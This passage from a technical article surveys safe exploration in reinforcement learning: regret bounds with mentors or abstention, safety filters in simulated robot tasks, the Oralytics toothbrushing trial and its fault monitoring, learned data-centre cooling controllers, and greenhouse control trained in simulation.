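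If n numbers describe each input, the regret and the number of questions over T steps both grow no faster than T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), ignoring logarithmic factors. That power is always below 1, so regret per step and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question shrink towards zero. Earlier proofs for irreversible settings with a mentor, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy in 2019, covered only a finite number of states. The learner could eventually ask about every one of them, but a real system may never see exactly the same state twice.

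### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

As the number of AI systems grows, it may become impractical to give each one a human supervisor. Liaw and Plaut therefore replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. The system already has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. At each step it either commits, which means following that policy, or abstains, which always earns 0. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. ‖x‖ is the distance from input x to a reference input that is completely familiar and where committing earns a positive reward.

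They first prove that caution is necessary. The theorem concerns inputs whose average distance from the familiar point is infinite, which is possible even though each input's distance is finite. If the distance is 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, 4 with probability one eighth and so on, each possibility adds one half to the average, and the sum has no limit. For any such distribution, there is a reward function that gives infinite expected regret to every algorithm that always commits on its first step. The proof is short:

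- Let the reward for committing be 1 − L‖x‖, which falls steadily with distance.
- Regret is never negative on any step, so the total regret is at least the regret on the first step.
- Abstaining on the first step would have earned 0, so committing there has a regret of at least 0 − (1 − L‖x₁‖), or L‖x₁‖ − 1.
- The expected value of this is L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite.

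Many standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every option once, so the theorem applies to them. A small change to the proof extends the theorem to algorithms that commit at first with some fixed probability, or that abstain for a fixed number of steps and then commit without checking how unfamiliar the input is.

Their other theorem shows that the problem in Heaven or Hell can remain even when the learner has the option to do nothing. Suppose every input is at distance T, where T is also the number of steps. In one possible world committing always earns 1, and in another it earns 1 − LT. Abstaining doesn't reveal which world is real. A learner that never commits loses T points in the good world, while one that commits even once loses at least LT − 1 in the bad world. If the two worlds are equally likely, every strategy has an expected regret of at least T/2 or (LT − 1)/2, whichever is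 smaller, so regret per step can't shrink to zero.

Between these extremes, some inputs are familiar enough to test. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar point, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the results show with high confidence that committing there does harm. Mistakes still happen inside the region, but the harm from each is limited. The method also needs inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

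Simulations compared the cautious algorithm with a standard bandit algorithm on inputs described by one number, for up to 500,000 steps. Both did well when committing was always good, or when very distant inputs were rare. The standard algorithm had extremely high regret when distant inputs were common and committing on them did harm. In that test, the reward for committing on an input x was 1 − |x|, and the inputs followed a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. The largest of 500,000 such inputs is typically hundreds of thousands of units from the centre, so committing on it loses hundreds of thousands of points. The cautious algorithm's trusted region had a radius of about 13, which limited the loss from any one step to about 12 points. The tradeoff was that it abstained on about 5% of inputs, including in the test where committing was always good.

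### How much the guarantees are worth

The guarantees weaken quickly as inputs take more numbers to describe. The table applies the 2025 formula, without constants and logarithms, to inputs described by one to ten numbers. Its figures are also roughly the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor.

| Numbers describing each input | Average regret per step after a million steps | Steps needed to bring it down to 0.03 |
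|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1 million |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 billion |
| 5 | 0.32 | 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10³³ |

At one step per second, a billion steps take 32 years and 10¹⁸ steps take more than twice the age of the universe. The learner needs so many steps because it needs an answer near almost every input it might meet, and the number of answers required multiplies with each added dimension. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with stored data, which could greatly reduce the number of questions. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

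The abstention guarantee is also only informative over very long runs. For inputs described by one number, the main term of its regret bound after a million steps is about 1.9 points per step, ignoring constants, while a system that always abstained could lose at most 1 point per step. The simulations had much better results than the bound, so it is probably far too pessimistic for easy cases, but a deployer can't present the bound as proof of safety.

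The 2024 and 2025 proofs also require the learner to measure perfectly how similar two inputs are, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that building one is a major open problem. In the one-number example, the total extra risk of 0.032 depends on every mistake being mild, so the guarantee no longer holds if the detector passes even one unfamiliar input as familiar and the action taken there is fatal.

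The mentor also has to be good, because the learner is only guaranteed to do almost as well as the mentor. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so does a learner that matches it perfectly. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that where no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task. In Kosoy's model, the learner can eventually outperform its mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. None of these models includes a mentor who is unavailable or who answers too slowly for the learner to act in time.

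Abstention requires that doing nothing is safe. This holds for a system that suggests diagnoses to a doctor who can work without it, but not for a drone in the air, and not always for a car, even though a car can stop.

### Constrained learning and safe starting policies

Engineers have mostly used a less strict idea of safety than these proofs do. In 2019 researchers at the AI company OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for robots that have to avoid hazards. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach. The learner receives a reward for progress and a separate cost for unsafe events, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a set limit.

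Because the cost is kept separate, a robot can't make up for a collision by finishing sooner. But the budget limits only an average, so a budget of 0.01 collisions per trip permits an average of one collision in every 100 trips, whether it causes a scratch or a death. In most versions, the limit applies to the finished policy and not to training, and the learner finds out which actions incur a cost by taking them.

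*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of violations during training on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. A simulated car had to reach a goal, or drive fast around a circle, without hitting pillars or crossing walls. CPO, a well-known constrained method, had the most violations on the goal task. On the circle task, an ordinary method had the most, and its only protection was that each violation ended the attempt.

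Their own method passes every action through a safety filter. Before the car acts, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback policy that tries to stop the car. If the car stops safely in the simulation, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task, and it ended up performing at least as well as the unfiltered methods. Another filter needed less computation because it used a neural network to estimate the danger without simulating the outcome. It allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method.

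Oh and colleagues also prove that a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and no others, does not reduce long-run performance. The zero in their experiment depends on two favourable conditions. A stationary car is safe in these tasks, and the filter can accurately simulate what the car will do next. The count also leaves out the fallback policy's training, which took place earlier in the simulator.

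*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) covers two tasks in which doing nothing leads to failure. One is to move a cart while balancing a pole on it, and the other is to fly a simulated drone to a series of points. The researchers first trained a safety policy for at least 2 million steps in a simulator, where mistakes did no harm. A new policy then learned the task itself, and the safety policy took over whenever its estimate of the risk exceeded a threshold.

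In its worst run on each task, this system made 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps with the cart and 7 in a million steps with the drone. Some runs had none. Limiting mistakes meant that the system reached fewer goals on the cart task, about 70% compared with 98% for an unprotected learner, partly because some goals were close to the edge of the track. A lower risk threshold eliminated mistakes in every cart run, but the system then reached very few goals.

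All the mistakes the researchers analysed on the cart task happened while the safety policy was in control. The system had detected the danger but switched to it too late. In a typical case, the networks' risk estimates differed widely just before the failure, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in such situations. The results also varied greatly with the initial training. One safety policy allowed no mistakes in three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25.

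*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to a physical remote-controlled race car that had to reach a point behind three tyres. The algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on stored data. Before each action, it adds the car's penalty for unsafe behaviour so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further penalty if the car takes that action and then returns to the cautious policy. If the limit is 10 and the penalty so far is 4, an action with an estimate of 5 goes ahead, but an estimate of 7 makes the cautious policy take over. The estimate includes a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as the car collects data, which gives the car more freedom.

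Over five training runs, the race car stayed within its cost budget and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. SOOPER also stayed within budget on all the simulated tasks, and none of the three rival methods did. Safety here again means an acceptable total cost, so a car can touch a tyre and still be within budget. The method also assumes that someone returns the car to a starting position after each attempt. Wendl and colleagues describe learning without such resets as an open problem.

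Theorists still often accept some early violations of safety limits. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an algorithm that may exceed its safety limit by a bounded amount while it estimates how its surroundings behave, and then, with high probability, never exceeds it again. That guarantee is strong for a machine whose early errors only wear out a part, but in Heaven or Hell the first step could be fatal.

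## An oral-health trial in which the algorithm learned from its patients

Oralytics is a smartphone app that sends people messages about brushing their teeth. Its learning algorithm needs no safety filter, because the worst it can do is send an unwelcome message or fail to send a useful one. Its developers could therefore let it learn from patients during a registered clinical trial.

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024, as Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. It enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 70 days each. Each patient received an electric toothbrush that recorded how long and how hard they brushed. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a message before the patient's usual brushing time, for a total of 140 decisions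 per person and about 11,000 overall. A message might offer a gift, a donation to charity, a quiz question or feedback on recent brushing.

Every Sunday the algorithm updated its policy using data from everyone who had taken part so far. About five people joined every two weeks, so later participants started with a policy based on earlier participants' results.

### How the algorithm chose

The trial's bandit algorithm estimates how much more a participant would brush if sent a message, given the time of day, their recent brushing, how many messages they recently received and whether they opened the app the day before.

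The algorithm would make only 140 decisions per person, too few to start from nothing, so the developers gave it a prior, a starting estimate with a stated uncertainty. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the prior, based on a study of 32 people. None of them received messages, so the study showed how people brush unprompted but not how messages affect their brushing. The prior in the main trial put the average effect of a message at 53 extra seconds for people who had opened the app the day before and at zero for everyone else, with wide uncertainty around both figures.

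The developers also pooled all participants' data in one shared model, which helps the algorithm learn faster but makes its advice less personal. When they later re-ran the trial in a simulator built from its data, pooling produced an average of 69.7 seconds of good brushing per occasion, compared with 69.4 seconds for a separate model per person, a difference too small to matter for dental health.

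The reward starts as the seconds spent brushing minus any seconds of pressing too hard, capped at 180 so that overbrushing adds nothing. If the algorithm sent a message, the reward may also include a penalty for burdening the participant. In the 2022 design, one penalty applied to people who already brushed well (above 111 seconds on average) and had received messages on more than about half of recent occasions. Another applied to anyone who had received them on more than about 80%. A more complex algorithm could have learned how today's message affects next week's response, but Trella and colleagues expected the trial to produce too little data for that, so they used the penalty as a rough substitute. They still judged the algorithm only on brushing.

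### What the limits on probability cost

The algorithm set the probability of sending a message between 20% and 80%, then drew at random to determine whether to send it. Even when the evidence strongly favoured a message, there was at least a 20% chance that it would send none.

Suppose that a message adds 10 seconds of brushing on average in some situation, and that this situation comes up 1,000 times. Brushing in the trial was very variable, mostly because people skipped nearly half of all occasions, and its standard deviation for one person was about 62 seconds. If p is the probability of a message and the occasions are independent, the 95% margin of error in the measured effect is

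1.96 × 62 / √(1,000 × p × (1 − p))

| Probability of a message | Brushing lost per occasion | Occasions without a message | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 seconds | 500 | ±8 seconds |
| 80% | 2 seconds | 200 | ±10 seconds |
| 99% | 0.1 seconds | 10 | ±39 seconds |
| 100% | none | 0 | no estimate possible |

If the chance of sending the message is capped at 80%, a participant at that cap would need 87.5 days to gain as much brushing as they would in 70 days if the algorithm always sent it, but researchers can just about detect the message's effect. With a 99% cap, the loss in brushing almost disappears, but researchers would need about 16 times as many occasions to measure the effect equally well.

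The limits also help researchers estimate how a different policy would have done. They can weight each recorded occasion by one divided by the probability of the choice the algorithm made. With a minimum probability of 20%, no occasion counts more than five times, but if the minimum were 1%, a single unusual evening could count a hundred times and decide the result.

Another problem arises when messages make no difference. A standard bandit algorithm of this type sends a message with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence so far, that the message helps. If the true effect is zero, that chance depends on luck and never settles, so one run of the trial might send messages nearly always and another almost never. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) shows that many standard statistical methods can then give answers that differ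 between repetitions of a trial, however many people take part. Oralytics avoids this by using a smooth curve to set the probability from the estimated size of the effect, so that the probability settles at one value as the estimate approaches zero.

### Faults during the trial

The team couldn't simply repair the algorithm as problems arose, because changes during a registered trial make its results hard to interpret. They fixed their responses in advance. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, rank faults by severity:

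- Red faults harm participants' experience or ruin the data, for example when someone gets far too many messages or the database fails to save records. They need immediate repair.
- Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or from using its latest policy. They are less urgent because a fallback takes over.
- Green faults need only a written record, so that analysts can allow for them later.

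Every morning the system prepared a schedule of messages for the rest of each participant's 70 days, and the phone stored it when the participant opened the app. The schedule was based on current data for that day and partly guessed data for the next two weeks. After that, each occasion had a 50% chance of a message. A phone that lost contact with the system could therefore keep delivering messages from its stored schedule.

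The monitoring software reported yellow faults on 15 occasions, counting each day of a fault separately:

| Fault | Days | Participants affected each day | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server went down | 4 | 23 or 24 | Phones used the last schedule they had stored |
| The algorithm couldn't read its database | 3 | 1 to 5 | The system chose each message with a 50% chance |
| Data from the app were missing or unreadable | 8 | 1 | The system stored the record but did not learn from it |

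Automatic emails alerted the developers to these faults. One occurred because, as more participants joined, the algorithm's requests for data exceeded a limit set elsewhere in the system.

Staff found another fault, which the emails had missed, when they noticed on a dashboard that very few participants had any messages scheduled. The program that passed schedules to the phones had sent blank ones because it hadn't waited long enough for the algorithm to finish. The team corrected the fault the next business day and classed it as green, because the algorithm itself had worked correctly. But the affected participants got no messages, which was one of the harms the plan was supposed to prevent.

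The team recorded no red faults. However, an engineering error made seven participants' data unusable, and *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis, excluded ten participants because synchronisation problems had caused messages to arrive outside the 70 days. Losing around a tenth of the participants is serious for a trial of 79. The count of red faults probably leaves out these problems because the plan covered only faults in the algorithm, and they may have arisen elsewhere in the software.

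The most damaging fault was in the design, so no alarm could have caught it. Participants stated their usual brushing times once, at the start, and the system timed messages by those answers throughout. Gullapalli and colleagues found that brushing came before the message in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days that had both. If a timely message adds 10 seconds of brushing and a late one adds nothing, the average effect across those 1,808 half-days is about 5 seconds, and the algorithm needs nearly four times as much data to detect it as it would to detect a 10-second effect.

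Some participants had much more irregular routines than others. In *SigmaScheduling*, Gazi, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) propose sending messages earlier to people whose brushing times are hard to predict. On the trial's records, messages sent this way would have arrived before at least eight in ten brushings for about 95% of participants, compared with about 85% of participants with a fixed lead time. However, the average message would have come four and a half hours before brushing under either method, and many people would have forgotten it by then.

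### Whether the algorithm learned anything useful

The trial's registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, gives the primary aim as finding out whether a message improves the brushing that follows. A search found no published answer, but the data can provide one because random draws determined whether each message was sent. It is harder to tell whether learning helped, because every participant had the learning algorithm and no comparison group received messages by a fixed rule.

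The available evidence is about the algorithm's estimates. For each of 16 situations, Trella and colleagues simulated the whole trial 500 times, assuming that messages had no effect in that situation. They then checked whether the algorithm's estimates in the real trial had moved further than chance alone would explain.

The algorithm learned that a message helps on evenings when participants had been brushing badly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned that a message doesn't help on mornings when participants were already brushing almost ideally, had received several messages and had opened the app. A third result was a false alarm. On mornings with poor brushing and several recent messages, the estimated effect of a message rose week after week, but simulations in which messages had no effect produced very similar curves.

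The two positive results are plausible, and the false alarm shows that the test can reject a pattern that looks convincing. But Trella and colleagues report no correction for examining 16 situations, one of which could easily stand out by chance. The results also do not show that anyone brushed better because the algorithm learned.

A larger trial, now under way, was due to start in January 2026 with 230 adults and finish in September 2027, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of its registration. Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial* says that one group gets standard instruction and feedback on brushing for 19 weeks, and the other also gets coaching through Oralytics. This time the system also learns when each person brushes. The trial should show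 whether the coaching as a whole works, but not how much of any benefit comes from learning, because the control group gets no coaching.

### From messages to drugs

Several of the protections in Oralytics, most clearly the 20% minimum, work only because a wrong message does so little harm. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of a group of patients, the alternative causes none, and the algorithm has already learned this. Over 1,000 decisions, the minimum would still require giving the drug 200 times, which would cause about four serious bleeds.

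Doctors usually justify assigning treatments at random by equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better. A learning algorithm is meant to remove that uncertainty during the trial, but a fixed minimum probability for each treatment means that patients are still randomised afterwards. A drug trial could apply the minimum only to treatments that doctors still consider about equally good for the patient, and drop a treatment once the evidence against it is strong enough. Trella and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that when an action may have side effects, as a drug does, the patient's current condition has to restrict which actions the algorithm may choose.

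The fallbacks would have to change too. A coin toss is a reasonable way to decide on a message when the database fails, but for a drug the fallback has to be the patient's usual treatment. Even a fault that lasts only a day could do too much harm. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes one in MiWaves, a similar trial with 122 young cannabis users. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list still included them, and the algorithm gave one participant the decision meant for another. The developers fixed this within a day, but the same mix-up with insulin doses could kill someone in an hour.

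Evidence about harm also comes more slowly. The toothbrush data usually reached the algorithm by the next day, but kidney damage may take months to show. Until then, an algorithm that updates every Sunday would count the drug as a success. Even if a trial of 79 patients found no injuries, the true injury rate could still be nearly 4%, by the rule of three.

Researchers can avoid experimenting on patients by learning treatment rules from hospital records, a form of offline learning. But doctors don't choose treatments at random, and the records may not contain their reasons. Suppose a hospital has 100 mildly ill patients, of whom 5% die whatever treatment they get, and 100 severely ill patients, of whom 25% do. If doctors give a useless drug to 20 of the mild cases and 80 of the severe ones, 21 of the 100 patients on the drug die, compared with 9 of the 100 without it. An algorithm without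 data on how ill the patients were would estimate that the drug more than doubles the death rate.

More records of the same kind would only reinforce the algorithm's conclusion. Oralytics doesn't have this problem, because its developers know the exact probability with which it sent each message. A hospital could get the same advantage on a small scale by randomising only between doses that its doctors already consider interchangeable.

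## Data-centre cooling learned from cautious trials and from records

Engineers who want an AI system to cool a data centre also have to choose whether it learns from experiments or from old records, and they have tried both on working equipment. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat. Cooling units on the server floor draw in the hot air, pass it over pipes of cold water and blow it back to the servers. Each unit has two controls, a fan speed and a valve that sets the flow of water. Too much cooling wastes power, and too little can slow or damage the servers.

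Most cooling units have a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a formula that adjusts the fan and valve according to how far a reading is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Engineers tune these controllers by hand and leave a wide safety margin. Each controller responds only to nearby sensors, so some units may run at full power while others do little. A controller that accounted for how every unit affects every aisle could divide the cooling among them, but someone first has to measure those effects.

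### Three hours of random changes at Google

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on a large Google server floor with dozens of cooling units. Every 30 seconds, a program changed each fan speed and valve setting by a random amount. No single change could exceed a fixed maximum, because large jumps can wear out the hardware, and every setting had to stay within a safe range based on past operation.

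Suppose a fan may run at 40% to 80% of full speed and may change by at most 2 percentage points at a time. After ten minutes, its speed will typically be about 5 points from where it started, and after three hours it will have covered most of its range. Halving the maximum change would make the trial gentler, but the fan would need 12 hours to cover the same range.

Each unit's changes were independent of the others', so the learner could tell their effects apart. This also made the trial safer, because some fans sped up while others slowed down. The average speed of six such fans varies about 40% as much as the speed of one.

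The limits applied to the fans and valves, and the published procedure includes no temperature at which exploration would stop. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, where the work appeared, asked whether the team was also monitoring temperatures at critical points.

The learner fitted a linear model to the results. The model predicts each temperature and air pressure as a weighted sum of the last five readings from nearby sensors and the last five settings of nearby units, plus the latest water temperature and server load. Units in similar positions share the same weights, so data from one unit also improve predictions for others. This is partly why three hours were enough, whereas engineers typically need weeks to set up the controls of a new server floor.

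A planner then uses the model to choose the settings, a method known as model-predictive control. Every 30 seconds it searches for the sequence of future settings with the lowest predicted penalty. The penalty rises as temperatures and pressures move away from their targets and as the units use more power and water. The planner carries out only the first step, takes new readings and plans again, so the next plan can correct the effects of small errors in the model.

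Lazic and colleagues ran the same planner with three models, each trained on different data, for about a day per model. The cost figures below have no stated unit and cover only the times when conditions were close to their targets.

| Training data | Share of data close to targets | Average cost of power and water |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random changes | 86% | 110 |
| A week of records from the PID controllers | 77% | 118 |
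| 3 hours of always using the settings that looked best so far | 88% | 140 |

The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the random trial but produced a worse controller. Records contain less information about how the equipment works when the old controller did its job well. For example, suppose a PID controller holds the air leaving a unit at 25 °C by opening the valve from 40% to 60% whenever the servers get busier. The records then show the same temperature at both valve settings, and a model can fit them perfectly by assuming that the valve has no effect.

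The third learner never explored, and its controller cost 27% more to run than the first learner's. The water was warmer on its test day, but the controller still cost at least 18% more when Lazic and colleagues compared periods with similar water temperatures and server loads.

They estimate from a few days of operation that their best controller could save about 9% of the cost of cooling the server floor. But the existing controllers were cheaper when the water was cold and the servers were not busy.

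### Why untried actions look good in old records

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cooling policy for two server rooms that run a large video-sharing website, in a commercial data centre in China. They trained it on about 320,000 existing records, each with over 100 numbers, without any experiments. The records spanned 20 months in one room and 15 months in the other. PID controllers had run the rooms throughout, and staff had rarely changed the controllers' targets, so the records cover only a narrow band of fan speeds and valve positions.

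Such records are a particular problem for reinforcement learning. The learner estimates the value of each action in each situation, meaning its expected immediate and future reward, and the policy favours the action with the highest estimate. The data correct these estimates only for recorded actions.

Suppose the fans in the records always ran at 60% to 80% of full speed and the room never overheated. A fan's power use grows with the cube of its speed, so at 30% it would use only about 8% as much power as at 70%. With no overheating in the records, the learner may give 30% a very high value. A learner that could experiment would try this speed, record the rising temperature and lower its estimate. An offline learner can't run that test, so its estimate stays high and its policy may choose 30%.

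This can happen even if the estimates are too low as often as they are too high. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate, which will be about 1.5 on average. The learner also uses this estimate to value the situation one step earlier, so the error spreads backwards. If each later step counts 99% as much as the one before, as in Zhan and colleagues' method, an overestimate of 1.5 at every step adds up to about 150.

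Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, define the resulting error as

error = average of (true value − estimated value) over the situations and actions the new policy produces

The records limit this error only where the new policy behaves like the old controller.

### Staying close to the records

Zhan and colleagues limited the problem in two ways. First, they built a model of the room that includes some physics. It treats sensors and cooling units as points in a network, linking neighbouring sensors to each other and each unit to the sensors it affects. One part of the model predicts how conditions will change over the next five minutes, and another starts from the later conditions and predicts the same change in reverse. If the first part predicts that an aisle will warm by 0.4 °C, the second should start from the warmer aisle and predict a fall of 0.4 °C.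 The check only requires the two predictions to agree, not that heat can actually flow backwards. A disagreement is a sign that the model is unreliable for that action.

They then trained the policy to maximise

λ × estimated value − (proposed action − recorded action)² − disagreement between the two predictions

The middle term discourages actions far from the recorded one. If a fan ran at 70% in a record, the penalty for proposing 40% is 36 times the penalty for proposing 65%. The last term discourages actions for which the model's predictions are inconsistent with each other. λ sets the weight of the estimated value relative to these two penalties. Zhan and colleagues found that raising λ moderately saved more energy.

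The reward subtracts the cube of each fan speed, the valve openings and penalties for high temperatures. The penalty for a warm aisle is ln(1 + e^(T − limit)), which is 0.13 at 2 °C below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at 2 °C above it. Staying well below the limit therefore reduces the penalty, but crossing it can still increase the total reward if the energy saving is large enough. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not ensure safety in unusual conditions.

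### Four units, then six, then all

Before the policy controlled anything, Zhan and colleagues tested it on stored data and inspected the settings it proposed. At first, the operator let them control only four cooling units per room. The savings below are reductions in the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' energy use.

| Units under the learned policy | Test period in 2024 | Saving in Room A | Saving in Room B |
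|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Parts of three days in May | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | Six days in September | 16% | 16% |
| All (11 in Room A, 10 in Room B) | One day in Room A and two in Room B, October–November | 21% | 20% |

The policy mostly slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly. Because of the cube rule, running a fan 7% slower cuts its power use by 20%. The method penalises departures from past practice, but a policy could still save this much with only a small departure.

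The comparison has weaknesses. The PID figures come from parts of two days in May, but the tests with all units took place in autumn. The savings also leave out the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water, though Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in water temperature or pump speed after the policy took over. In Room B, the cooling units' energy use fell from about 6% of the servers' to about 5%, a saving of roughly 7 kilowatts on a load of 600.

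Other offline methods were less safe. Zhan and colleagues compared several on a small test system with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a stricter temperature limit, running each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers its value estimates for actions outside the records, still let the air get too warm, as did an older method for cooling data centres. The physics-informed policy stayed within the limit throughout.

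### What 2,000 clean hours prove

The policy ran in the data centre for over 2,000 hours without breaking the 25 °C limit for the air that enters the servers. If those hours were independent, the rule of three would rule out only violation rates above about one in 670 hours, or about 13 a year. Consecutive hours have similar weather and server loads, so the record contains fewer independent tests than this calculation assumes. The energy comparisons include only about 80 hours with every unit under the policy, which alone would rule out only rates above about one in 27 hours.

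In the earlier stages, the units still under PID control served as a backup. When the policy ran four units, six or seven others could increase their cooling if an aisle became too warm, so a violation required both a bad decision by the policy and a failure of the other units to make up for it. The absence of violations is therefore evidence about the policy and the PID units together, and each stage left fewer units as backup. Zhan and colleagues do not report how often the PID units had to compensate, or describe an automatic return to PID control once the policy ran every unit.

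A backup can provide far more protection than a longer test. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous decision once every 670 hours, and the backup fails to correct one in 100 of these. Violations would then occur once every 67,000 hours, or about every eight years. To support the one-in-100 figure, engineers would have to deliberately give the backup bad settings and count how often it corrects them. They would also have to look for shared causes of failure, such as a broken temperature sensor that gives both controllers false readings.

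### Learning in a simulator first

Meta decided against letting a learner explore in its data centres because of the risk of overheating. In a 2024 account, Meta describes a simulator that calculates temperatures and energy use from a building's shape, materials, equipment, weather and server load. The learner starts from a real recorded situation, tries many actions in the simulator and trains the policy on those with the best predicted results. The simulator can include a heatwave that is missing from the records, or a new building that has none.

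In 2021 Meta began a pilot in one region, where the policy set the target for outside airflow. Over the next few years, fan energy fell by 20% on average and water use by 4%, and temperatures stayed within the permitted range. By 2024 Meta was introducing the system in its other existing data centres.

Zhang and colleagues propose running the simulator alongside the building as well, as a "digital twin" that sensor readings keep up to date. Several learned policies each propose an action, and the twin simulates the results. The system replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and an engineer can then approve the chosen action, change it or switch to a cautious fallback. The engineer's check may help operators accept the system, because in industry surveys that Zhang and colleagues cite, the share of operators who trust AI decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

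The system saved up to 4.09% of cooling energy, but only in tests inside the twin. The twin's predictions of total cooling power are off by 1.86% on average, nearly half the size of that saving. Some of that error probably cancels out when two policies are compared inside the twin.

More recent commercial systems combine a simulator with learning in use. They control liquid cooling in AI data centres, where servers can go from idle to full power within seconds. Phaidra (2026), which makes AI cooling controllers, says that PID controllers react to such jumps three to five minutes late because the liquid warms slowly. Its controller responds to the servers' power use, usually in under ten seconds. In tests on live systems, it reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80%, and the cloud company CoreWeave is extending it to its other liquid-cooled data centres. Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for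 gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) describes a controller that trained in a simulator and then improved during several hours of learning on a production system. Neither announcement gives the total hours of operation or the limits on exploration, so the rule of three can't be applied.

Operators with better control may also be tempted to reduce their safety margin. Suppose the coolant rises 4 °C above its target under PID control and only 1 °C under the learned controller. The operator could raise the target by 3 °C, save power on chilling and keep the same peak temperature. But if the learned controller then failed during a jump in load and PID control took over, the peak would be 3 °C higher than any the equipment had withstood before. To keep PID as a safe fallback, the operator would have to give up part of the power saving.

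### What each approach gives up

We can't tell from the reported savings which approach is best. Google's 9% is a share of costs, Zhan and colleagues' 14–21% covers the energy of the cooling units, and Meta's 20% covers only fans. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) reviewed the field in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* and found that the ranges of savings reported for different techniques overlap almost completely. Of the 28 control studies they examined, 18 used only simulation and five tested their methods on physical equipment or in a working data centre.

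Google's method puts real servers at some risk for a few hours. That risk seems worth taking where air temperatures change slowly and the planner can correct itself every 30 seconds. It would be harder to justify on a liquid-cooled floor, where power use can jump within seconds, unless the learner started with a policy trained in a simulator.

Learning from records avoids this risk but is unlikely to find a policy that differs much from past practice. For example, the best plan for a quiet night might be to switch off three of the 11 units. If the PID controllers never did that, the records contain no evidence that it works, and the penalty for unrecorded actions steers the policy away from it. Zhan and colleagues suggest retraining every few months on new records. The new records would include the policy's own actions, so the range of familiar settings could gradually widen. But the system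 would then be learning while it runs the cooling, though very slowly.

A simulator allows a much wider search, but the resulting policy is only as good as the simulator's match to the real building. Zhan and colleagues consider accurate simulators of server rooms too expensive and difficult to build, whereas Meta's worked well enough to cut its fan energy by a fifth. They may disagree because their tasks differ. Meta's policy set an airflow target in buildings that tolerate 18 to 30 °C, while Zhan and colleagues had to coordinate up to 22 fan and valve settings in one room under a limit of 25 °C. A simulator error of 1 °C matters much less for Meta's task.

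An operator with years of uninformative records could also combine the first two approaches, much as a hospital could randomise between interchangeable doses. The existing controllers would make small random changes for a few hours, under limits like Google's. An offline learner could then use the new records to correct some of its estimates.

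## Greenhouses run by controllers trained in simulation

Like a data-centre simulator, a greenhouse simulator has to predict how heat and air move, but it also has to predict the growth of a crop, which may not show the effect of a cold week until harvest. Growers choose targets for temperature, carbon dioxide (CO₂), light and water, and a climate computer works the heaters, vents, lamps and screens to reach them. A controller would take far too long to learn to choose these targets by trial and error on real plants. A winter cucumber crop takes four months, so a thousand attempts in one greenhouse would take more than 300 years.

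Developers therefore train such controllers in simulators. In two trials at Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands, controllers that had never grown a full crop managed real plants.

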